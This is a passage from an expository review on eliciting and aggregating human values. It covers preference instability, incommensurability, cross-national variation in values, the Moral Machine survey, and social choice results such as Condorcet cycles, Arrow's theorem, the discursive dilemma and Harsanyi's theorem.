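| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 52.9% of the choices. On the three difficult pairs, the average participant gave their more common answer 86–88% of the time, compared with at least 99% on the three easy pairs. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, any two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated pair. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants switched sides.

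Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. For the pair in the table, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. When a pop-up window asked them to confirm, they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers were least stable when a person's own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that people waver when the decision is close.

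The most reassuring interpretation is that respondents were indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can pick either without changing their mind. Boerstler and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, but close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights. Almost everyone prefers a patient who compares better on every feature, whatever weights they give those features. Only a hard choice can show how many years on the waiting list would make up for ten years of life, and hard choices are the ones on which people's answers change.

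Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. The gap is small partly because the models of the same person used one session each, and so contained more estimation error than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. When the same-person comparison was repeated for a simulated person who follows one fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed on about 89% of pairs. Real people therefore do seem to vary from day to day, though by less than the 80% figure alone suggests.

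How much this instability matters depends on how the data are used. Suppose that 60% of people favour Patient A and everyone gives the opposite of their preferred answer 14% of the time. The survey will show about 57% for Patient A (0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14), which gets the majority right but makes people look slightly more divided than they are. When a value system is estimated for one person from a single session, other people's answers can't offset that person's errors. Boerstler and colleagues consider 80–90% stability good enough for many purposes, but want researchers to repeat their questions when the stakes are as high as who gets a kidney. Their participants were few, mostly American, and had no stake in the outcome, so doctors or patients might be more or less consistent.

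Even perfect stability wouldn't prove that a preference existed beforehand, because someone could construct the same answer each time they were asked the same question. To test for construction, researchers need to change the form of the question, as the experiments with bets did, but this study changed only the order in which things appeared.

### Values trade off at fixed rates

The linear score assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, and that the exchange rate between them stays the same. This is reasonable for train journeys, because few people would object to putting a price on a minute of travel time.

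Other trade-offs are harder to put on one scale, and philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale exists. A standard test is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. Someone indifferent between two routes will take whichever becomes a franc cheaper. But someone who has to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may have no idea what to do, and adding one more stranger won't help. If the two options had been equal in value, the extra life should have settled the choice.

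Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, build this difference into a model of one person. They add up the weighted evidence for each option separately instead of subtracting one total from the other straight away. If there is little evidence on either side, the person is indifferent. If there is a lot on both sides and the totals are close, the person is in conflict. In the following table, the numbers are invented, with Flanigan and Si's threshold of 0.25 for each test:

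| Choice | Evidence for the first option | Evidence for the second option | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| Save your mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Save your mother or one stranger | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Clear preference |

The logit formula uses only the difference, so it treats the first two choices as identical.

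Some evidence suggests that conflict of this kind is common. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions, and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. One interviewee said of a choice between two patients, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But the signs included hedging and self-correction, which many people do whenever they think aloud. Only eight people showed such signs on at least two of their three decisions, which is perhaps the more informative number.

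Flanigan and Si simulated conflicted people who were forced to answer a survey. Some tossed a coin, some followed whichever of their priorities mattered most, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. Flanigan and Si then used a standard model to estimate the weights these people gave their priorities. The error in the weights was 14–24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights were usually fine, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but the worst single decision lost between 17% and 39% of the most that could have been at stake. So forced answers may be good enough for routine choices while still giving a misleading description of what someone values, and they can lead to very bad decisions in unusual cases.

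Letting people answer "I can't decide" worked better than forcing them to choose. In one setting, the model that used these answers had an error of 0.014 in its weights after 100 questions, on a scale that runs to 2, compared with 0.16 for a model that received only forced answers. But the simulated people reported their indecision honestly. Real people might use the extra option to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

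Their most troubling result concerns values that no single comparison can reveal. Suppose a rule has to divide two goods between Ana and Ben. Someone cares almost entirely about each of them getting one, but slightly favors Ana, who is a relative. A researcher asks this person who should get the first good, and separately who should get the second. Caring about equality doesn't settle either question, because whether the split is equal depends on who gets the other good. The slight bias therefore decides both answers, and a model fitted to them represents the person as caring only about family. A rule based on that model gives both goods to Ana, which is close to the worst outcome by the person's own standards.

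Flanigan and Si prove that, in their model, no number of these one-at-a-time questions can reveal how much the person cares about equality. Researchers would have to ask about the whole rule, or ask people directly what they want it to achieve. This is a serious gap for any attempt to represent a population, because fairness between groups is something people want from a public policy as a whole. The problem doesn't arise for values that apply to one case at a time, such as the number of lives saved, and Flanigan and Si don't want to abandon pairwise comparisons.

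### People mean the same thing by a value

Combining many people's answers makes sense only if the answers are comparable. Survey researchers test this under the name of measurement invariance. They model each answer as

answer = a + b × (importance of the value to the person) + error

Here b is how strongly answers to the question depend on the value, and a is the baseline answer. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as age or attitudes to immigration. To compare the countries' averages, they need a to be the same as well. If a is half a point higher in one country because of a translation or a local custom, people there will appear to care more about the value than they do. Centring each person's answers, as described earlier, removes a general tendency to give high ratings, but it can't correct a problem with one question.

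In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz ran these tests on the Schwartz questions in the European Social Survey, using data from 20 countries. They could separate only seven distinct values instead of ten. Answers reflected the values similarly enough across countries for researchers to study how values relate to other things, but they could safely compare averages only within certain subsets of countries. One defence of wider comparisons is that the full test is very strict, and researchers can sometimes make do with a few questions that work the same way everywhere. That may justify comparing two countries, but it gives less support for pooling the answers of many countries into one set of weights.

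Passing the test still wouldn't show that people share a grounding, because the questionnaire doesn't mention any options. A researcher who wrongly assumes they share one can get people's priorities backwards.

Suppose Dale gives security a weight of 0.8 and liberty a weight of 0.2. He opposes gun control because he thinks it harms both, so he scores it −1 on each. A researcher assumes a shared grounding in which gun control scores +1 for security and −1 for liberty. If w is the weight on security, the total score is w − (1 − w), which is negative only when w is below 0.5. Since Dale opposes gun control, the researcher will wrongly conclude that he cares more about liberty than about security.

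Letting everyone keep their own grounding causes a different problem when the groundings are combined. Suppose half the population agrees with Dale, and the other half has the same weights but thinks gun control makes people safer. The average score for security is then zero, which would mean that gun control has no effect on security, and nobody believes that. Because security now contributes nothing, the small weight on liberty determines the result, and the aggregate value system opposes gun control with a score of −0.2.

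Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore recommend different approaches for different subjects. In traffic policy, almost everyone connects security with the chance of an accident, so a shared grounding is safe. It is also easier to work with, because researchers need to estimate only people's priorities and can compare them directly. Where interpretations differ slightly, averaging personal groundings is reasonable. Where interpretations are opposed, as with guns, Abia Alonso and colleagues prefer to have people agree on a definition first, perhaps through discussion, or to group people by interpretation and aggregate each group separately.

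The remedy mentioned earlier, splitting "security" into personal and public security, won't help if both sides use the word to mean their own families' safety but disagree about whether a gun in the house increases it. Better evidence about the effect of guns on safety would do more to settle that dispute than a longer list of values.

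## How much do people in one population differ in their values?

If nearly everyone in a country had the same value system, one system could easily represent them all. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from surveys designed to compare countries. These surveys cover about a thousand people in each country, so they also show how much people within a country differ.

### Variation within and between countries

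Researchers usually start by splitting the variance, a measure of how spread out people's answers are, into a part between countries and a part within them. Suppose two people in one country rate the importance of tradition 2 and 6, and two people in another country rate it 3 and 7. The countries' averages are 4 and 5. The variance of all four answers is 4.25, and only 0.25 of that comes from the gap between the averages. Differences between the countries therefore account for about 6% of the variance, and differences among people in the same country account for the other 94%.

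Even if differences between countries accounted for 10% of the variance in values, knowing a person's country would help little in predicting their values. Two people from the same country would still typically differ by about 95% (the square root of 0.9) as much as two people picked from anywhere in the world.

Geert Hofstede's surveys of IBM employees made national culture a standard topic in management research. But McSweeney (2013) points out in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* that nationality explained only 4.2% of the variance in Hofstede's data. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, which covers individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness and unease about uncertainty. They found that 16–21% of the variance in these values was between countries and 79–84% was within them.

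The analysis probably overestimates how much of the variation in individuals' values lies between countries, because each data point is the average of a sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, and averaging removes most of the differences among the people in it. The samples also weren't typical of national populations, with an average age of 29 and 14 years of education.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed individual answers from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and from representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that culture doesn't determine values in any strong sense. Only conformity, meaning restraint from acts that would upset others or break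 social rules, showed the pattern one would expect if each country had its own shared set of values.

Fischer and Schwartz tested for two possible distortions in how people rate their own values, and ruled out both. The first is that people judge themselves against their neighbours, which would hide real differences between countries. For example, a fairly traditional woman in a very traditional village might rate herself as not especially traditional. The second is that people in different countries have different habits in using rating scales.

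Choices give much the same result as ratings. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries on patience, risk, altruism, trust, and how readily they return favours or punish unfairness. To measure patience, they asked each person to choose between money today and more money in a year, then adjusted the later sum four times to estimate where the person was indifferent. They had picked the questions that best predicted choices with real money. Differences between countries accounted for between 7% and 13.5% of the variation, and the rest was within countries.

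The share varies considerably by topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated it for 243 questions in the latest round of the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries answered. Judges sorted many of the questions by topic, and the table gives the average share for several topics alongside some of Falk and colleagues' results.

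| Subject | Share of variation between countries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Religion | 26% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Migration | 17% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Patience | 13.5% | Falk and colleagues |
| Economy | 13% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Altruism | 12.3% | Falk and colleagues |
| Science and technology | 9% | Palikot and colleagues |
| Willingness to take risks | 9% | Falk and colleagues |
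| Willingness to punish unfairness | 7% | Falk and colleagues |

Differences between countries accounted for no more than half of the variation in answers to any single question in the World Values Survey. Even on sexuality, more than two thirds of the variation is among people who live in the same country.

Some of that variation is noise, since people give different answers to the same question on different days. Noise inflates the differences among compatriots but mostly cancels out of national averages, so the true between-country share is higher than the measured one. Falk and colleagues estimate that if two measurements of the same person correlate at 0.5, which is typical of single questions like theirs, the between-country shares roughly double, and the share for patience rises to 27%. Under a very pessimistic assumption of 0.33, the shares triple, which would put patience at about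 41%. Most of the variation would still be within countries.

Country, sex, age and self-rated maths skill together explained only 11–17% of the variation in Falk and colleagues' six measures. Using region instead of country raised this to 17–22%. Someone who knew all of these facts about a stranger would still know rather little about how patient or generous the stranger was.

### How much groups overlap

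Many studies report statistically significant differences between nations, but these differences can still be small. "Significant" only means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and in a large sample a tiny difference can pass that test. Falk and colleagues compared every pair of countries and found significant differences in about 80% of comparisons. *The balance of intrapersonal, interpersonal, and extra-personal values*, a 2025 comparison of about 10,000 people in the United States and Japan, found that the two countries differed significantly in the kinds of values people selected, but the strength of the association was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

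Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, recommend reporting how much two groups overlap. If answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of half a standard deviation, which psychologists call medium-sized, leaves an overlap of 80%. A large gap of 0.8 leaves 69%.

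One study measured how much the answers of different groups overlap, using data from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes. The average overlap was 84% between two countries, 91% between religious denominations, 96% between income groups, education levels and age groups, and 97% between women and men. The largest exceptions involved moral attitudes. Answers about sexual matters such as homosexuality and abortion overlapped by only 6% between Pakistan and the most permissive country, and answers about domestic violence overlapped by 28% between Rwanda and Sweden.

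Overlap figures are consistent with variance shares, though they seem much more reassuring. The average gap between countries in this study was 0.39 standard deviations. If national averages follow a bell curve, about 11% of the variance lies between countries, close to what Falk and colleagues found for economic preferences.

High overlap between groups doesn't mean that the people within each group agree. If two countries are each split evenly between people who think tradition is vital and people who despise it, their values overlap completely, but a single value system would represent neither country.

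These results bear on which groups, if any, deserve separate value systems. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. In their data, occupation, divided into seven categories, accounted for about half the variance in acceptance of unequal power, far more than country did. Hanel and colleagues, however, found that income and education separated people less than country did. Their evidence is better for this purpose because they used individual answers instead of sample averages. But they didn't test occupation, and they measured income relative to other people in the same country, so their results don't rule out the similarity between lawyers that Taras and colleagues suggest.

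### A ranking that most groups share

Large differences in values within a country weaken the case for a national value system because they limit how well any single set of weights can fit the people it covers. But the share of variance that lies within countries doesn't show how large those differences are. If everyone on Earth rated benevolence 5 or 6 out of 6, 90% of that small variation could still lie within countries.

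The best evidence for a shared value system is that very different societies, on average, rank values in a similar order. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that benevolence (care for the people one knows), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction consistently came near the top, while power, tradition and stimulation came near the bottom. A value system that ranks benevolence above power will therefore match the priorities of most people almost anywhere. Fischer and Schwartz likewise found that people rated values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important, and that consensus on these values was high.

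This evidence supports a single value system for humanity about as well as it supports one for France. Separate systems for France and Poland would have much the same values at the top and bottom, so any national character would lie in the smaller differences that remain. This similarity also complicates any measure of how well a national profile fits its citizens. Vader (2025), in *Cultural Normativity Index*, scores people by how closely they match their society's aggregate profile. A French person could score well just by ranking benevolence above power, which most Poles also do.

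A shared ranking also leaves many practical questions open. Suppose Paul and Mona both rank benevolence first, universalism second and security third. One policy fully serves benevolence but does nothing for the other two values, while another fully serves those two but does nothing for benevolence. The ranking alone doesn't determine which policy either of them would prefer.

| | Weights (benevolence, universalism, security) | First policy | Rival policy |
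|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mona | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

They agree on the ranking but disagree about the policy. Knowing that both rank power last doesn't help, because neither policy involves power.

Agreement also tends to weaken when the questions become more concrete. Palikot and colleagues found that the importance of family hardly varies between countries, while attitudes to sexuality vary more than any other category in their analysis. People can agree that family matters a great deal and still disagree about divorce or same-sex couples, just as the two sides of the gun control dispute share a value but differ in its grounding.

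*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Participants judged whether particular behaviours in particular situations were inconsiderate, vulgar or senseless. Across 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, the concerns they raised followed a similar pattern in more and less individualistic societies. So the concerns that ground people's judgements may be fairly similar, on average, for everyday manners, even if they differ widely for sex and religion.

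### Country averages can mislead about people

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson examined literacy in the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of about −0.53. But among individuals, immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States, with a correlation of about 0.12. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the existing population was relatively literate.

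To infer something about individuals from a pattern among group averages is called the ecological fallacy. A similar reversal appears in research on risk by Anke Becker and colleagues. According to a summary of the work, *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, but people in more developed countries are frequently less willing on average. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

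| | Incomes of three people | Their willingness to take risks | Average willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 10, 20, 30 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Richer country | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

Within each country, people with higher incomes are more willing to take risks. But the richer country has the lower average willingness to take risks, so someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that money makes people cautious.

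Values can behave in the same way. Individuals who prize authority tend to care less about being humble, and Schwartz's circle of individual values places power well away from tradition, which includes humility. But societies whose members on average value authority more also tend to value humility more, because a strict hierarchy needs both people who give orders and people who accept them. Schwartz therefore uses a separate set of dimensions to describe cultures. A value system that gives high weight to both authority and humility might accurately describe a hierarchical society but few of its members.

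The two levels don't always differ this much. In 2010 Ronald Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues found that the structure of values among individuals was broadly similar, though not identical, to the structure among country averages. Researchers can therefore use country averages to guess how values fit together for individuals, but they have to check the guess against individual data. For example, Falk and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between a country's average altruism and its average readiness to return favours. This doesn't show that more altruistic people are readier to return favours, and the researchers report the correlations among individuals separately.

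### Does averaging produce a coherent public?

The earlier doubt about whether preferences exist before anyone asks also applies to political opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most Americans had few organised political beliefs. Only about 12% used ideas like "liberal" or "conservative" with any confidence when they explained what they thought of parties and candidates. Converse also compared people's answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This would happen if 30% of people had a fixed view and the other 70% answered at random.

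In 1975 Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and explained these figures differently. He argued that most people had fairly stable views, which vague questions measured badly. If he is right, value inference can uncover people's views by asking each person more and better questions, but if Converse is right, many people have no views to uncover.

Converse was also writing about policy opinions, and people might have organised values without an organised ideology. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* offers some support for this. It used two US surveys from 2011 and 2012 to test the theory that two broad groups of values, concern for others and attachment to security and tradition, guide opinions in all the main areas of policy, and the results supported it.

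In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro accepted that individual answers are often unreliable but argued that the errors cancel out in large samples, so collective opinion can be sensible even when individuals are muddled. They examined more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated over several decades and found that American opinion as a whole was mostly stable. When it did change, it was usually an understandable response to events.

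Their reply depends on people's errors being independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another person more likely to make the same one. Let σ be the typical size of one person's error, n the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. Then

typical error of the average = σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If 1,000 people each make a typical error of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and their errors are uncorrelated, the average will be off by about 0.05 points. If the correlation between their errors is just 0.05, the average will be off by about 0.34 points. Surveying a million people would hardly help, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

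Shared errors are common in politics, where millions of people follow the same news and respond to the same slogans. In 1996 Larry Bartels used six US presidential elections to estimate how people would have voted if they had been fully informed. He found that aggregation reduced the effect of ignorance but didn't remove it. Sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have if voters had been fully informed. The estimate rests on the questionable assumption that poorly informed people, once informed, would vote like informed people of the same age, income, religion and so on. Still, it's hard to believe that political errors are close to independent.

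Even when errors cancel out, the average may be a view that nobody holds, as with the three friends' value systems. Page and Shapiro's argument explains only how unreliable answers can produce a reliable average.

### Different ways of organising the same issues

Converse looked for a single pattern of organised belief, in which someone who is liberal on one issue is liberal on others, but people might organise the same issues differently. In 2014 Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg searched for such differences in US election surveys from 1984 to 2004. Their method groups people by which opinions go together for them, rather than by which side they take. A committed liberal and a committed conservative belong to the same group because they agree about which positions go together.

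One study found three groups of people. "Ideologues" take the usual liberal or conservative side across issues. "Alternatives" tend to be conservative on moral questions and liberal on economic ones, or the reverse. "Agnostics" hold opinions that are only weakly connected to one another. Income, education and religiosity helped predict which group someone belonged to.

This is a problem for anyone who analyses the population as a whole. Suppose that moral and economic conservatism correlate at +0.5 among ideologues and −0.5 among alternatives, and that the two groups are equally large and have the same average opinions. The correlation in the combined data is zero. A researcher would conclude that people's moral and economic views are unrelated, as Converse might have predicted, although they are related in both groups.

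Agnostics are harder to interpret. They may have no organised beliefs, or they may organise them in ways that the surveys' questions don't capture.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices to date comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Around the world, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

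Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They summarised each country as nine numbers, one for each preference, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar numbers. This produced three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

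These three clusters are groups of national averages, although many news reports presented them as three moral cultures. They don't show that the people in a cluster agree with one another, or even that a typical Japanese respondent would choose differently from a typical Brazilian in most dilemmas. The visitors were volunteers, and most were young men who had been to college. Recruiting more people like them would have made the averages more precise but no more representative of other people.

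## If each person's values are coherent, will the aggregate be coherent?

Suppose researchers had solved all these problems of measurement and knew exactly how each person ranks their values. They would still have to combine the rankings, and the result can be incoherent even when every individual is perfectly coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this in 1785. Here is a version of his example in which three people rank values instead of candidates:

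| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Safety | Freedom | Equality |
| Bram | Freedom | Equality | Safety |
| Carla | Equality | Safety | Freedom |

Asha and Carla rank safety above freedom, so safety has a majority over freedom. Asha and Bram give freedom a majority over equality. A group with consistent priorities would then rank safety above equality, but Bram and Carla rank equality above safety, so the majority's priorities form a cycle.

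If the three decided by a series of votes, the winner would depend on the order. Someone who wants equality to win can start with safety against freedom. Safety wins, then loses to equality. Other orders would let safety or freedom win.

If three people each ranked three options at random, pairwise majority voting would produce a cycle only about 6% of the time. But a procedure that usually works may still fail on a particular dataset.

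### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example is a problem for one procedure, majority voting on pairs. Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, asked whether any procedure for combining rankings could do better. He set out conditions that a good one should meet, which now usually appear in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014):

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
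- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

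Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting on pairs fails only the social ordering condition.

Independence is the least obvious of the conditions. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, violates it. With four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The first voter therefore has a reason to lie about where they rank B, and Borda reportedly responded to this problem by saying he had intended the method for honest people.

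Some critics think independence demands too much. The political scientist Gerry Mackie pointed out that in the US presidential election of 2000, independence would require that the public's ranking of Bush and Gore not depend on what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant to the election. A person who ranks safety first and freedom tenth probably cares more about the difference between them than someone who ranks them first and second, and the Borda count uses that information. But the gap in rank also depends on how researchers draw up the list. If they divided the values between safety and freedom more finely, the gap would widen without any change in what people care about.

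### When people disagree along one line

Another way out is to require a procedure to handle only some sets of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa bear prefers hot, then warm, then cold. Mama bear has the reverse ranking. Baby bear prefers warm, then hot, then cold. These preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options form a line and each bear has a favourite point on it, liking the options less and less in each direction away from it.

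In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority voting always produces a ranking when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The voters can disagree about which point on the line is best, and the winner is the median voter's favourite. Here the line is temperature, and the median voter is Baby bear, who likes warm porridge best. Warm beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and beats cold with those of Papa and Baby.

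Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three rankings, by contrast, are not single-peaked along any line. Opinions on how much a city should spend on road safety may well be single-peaked, because budgets form a line. But Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, which doesn't rule out cycles. Suppose three values are equally spaced around the circle, and three people each stand slightly clockwise of a different value and rank the values by how close they are. Their rankings are the same as those of Asha, Bram and Carla.

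Some theorists hope that discussion will help people agree on what the issue is, even if they still disagree about the answer. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes moves preferences closer to single-peaked.

### Using more than rankings

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. One remedy is to have people grade each option, for example from "excellent" to "terrible", and then to order the options by their median grades. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem hadn't allowed for such methods.

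But grades help only if people use them in roughly the same way. If one person's "good" could be another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. Value questionnaires have the same problem, so researchers centre the answers of people who rate everything highly.

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that even an exact measure of how strongly each person feels isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. Escaping it also requires some interpersonal comparison, a judgement that something matters more to one person than to another. Arrow had excluded such comparisons because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

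It is hard to aggregate people's values without comparing how much each person gains or loses. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking a little money from Peter and giving it to Paul. Paul favours the proposal and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favour it and Peter would still oppose it. Someone who knew only their rankings couldn't tell the two cases apart.

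Value weights avoid cycles because adding numbers always yields a ranking. If Asha, Bram and Carla each give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to their first, second and third values, all three values tie with a total of 1.0. If Asha instead cares much more about safety than about anything else, with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, safety comes first with 1.2. But this relies on an interpersonal comparison that is easy to overlook. By making everyone's weights sum to one, the researcher assumes that all three people care equally in total, which nothing in their answers shows.

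### When one judgement depends on another

A value system contains priorities, a grounding and a ranking of options, and these have to fit together. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) showed how easily a group's judgements fail to fit together.

In one of their examples, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

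| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, but the majority accepts every reason for giving up the pay rise and still refuses to give it up. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they proved that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can guarantee, for every possible set of consistent individual judgements, collective judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that logically follows from them.

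Groups can avoid such contradictions in three ways, but each has a drawback. They can vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, but then these workers would give up a pay rise that none of them wants to give up. They can vote only on the conclusion, but then the group has no shared justification for it. Or they can require a large majority. With four propositions, accepting only those that get more than three quarters of the votes is enough to avoid contradictions. The workers would then decide to keep the pay rise but reach no collective view on any of the reasons.

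In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend this result from yes-or-no questions to numbers. They imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
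| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Average | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

Every expert's numbers multiply correctly. The averages don't, because €103,000 times 30 million is €3,090 billion. Medians fail too.

Dietrich and List proved that whenever three or more issues are connected in this way, no procedure can meet six conditions at once. The procedure would have to accept any consistent judgements, produce consistent judgements, treat everyone equally, and favour neither answer when the group splits between two. It would also have to settle each issue using only people's judgements on that issue, and keep its result the same when one more person comes to agree with it. Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to give up, but they proved that unless a procedure meets both, people can sometimes pull the result towards their own view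 by misreporting their judgements. Distance-based methods, which look for the consistent set of judgements closest to everyone's, do not settle each issue separately.

Value systems have the same problem. Three weights that must sum to one are connected, so the theorem applies to them. Averaging keeps the sum at one but is open to manipulation, since anyone who thinks the average weight on safety is too low can raise it by overstating their own. Medians resist exaggeration but needn't sum to one. Suppose Asha, Bram and Carla each assign the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a different order, so that each value receives each weight once. The median for each value is then 0.3, and the three medians add up to 0.9.

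Averaging also stops being consistent once the grounding is included, because scores come from multiplying weights by marks, and the average of the products can differ from the product of the averages. In the earlier example of Tom, Ruth and Inga, the average weights and average marks give scores of 4.3 for the car and 3.7 for car sharing, but the friends' own scores average 4.4 and 3.6. The gap is small here, but it can be large enough to reverse a decision.

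Dietrich and List also proved a result that offers some reassurance on questions of fact. Medians become more and more accurate as a group grows, if people judge independently and each has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. Accurate medians are also consistent, because the facts are. This could apply to whether a guard prevents electrocution, but it is much less clear that there is a correct weight for safety that a large enough group would find.

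### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi reached a more positive result by considering people's preferences among gambles as well as outcomes. He used expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s. A person satisfies the theory if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose Lena is indifferent between a holiday and a coin toss that gives her either a car or nothing. If we set the utility of the car at 1 and of nothing at 0, the holiday has a utility of 0.5.

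Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, the group's preferences satisfy it too, and the group obeys the Pareto condition. In the version that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out, this means that the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, and prefers a gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. It follows that

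group's utility = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is a positive weight, and so on.

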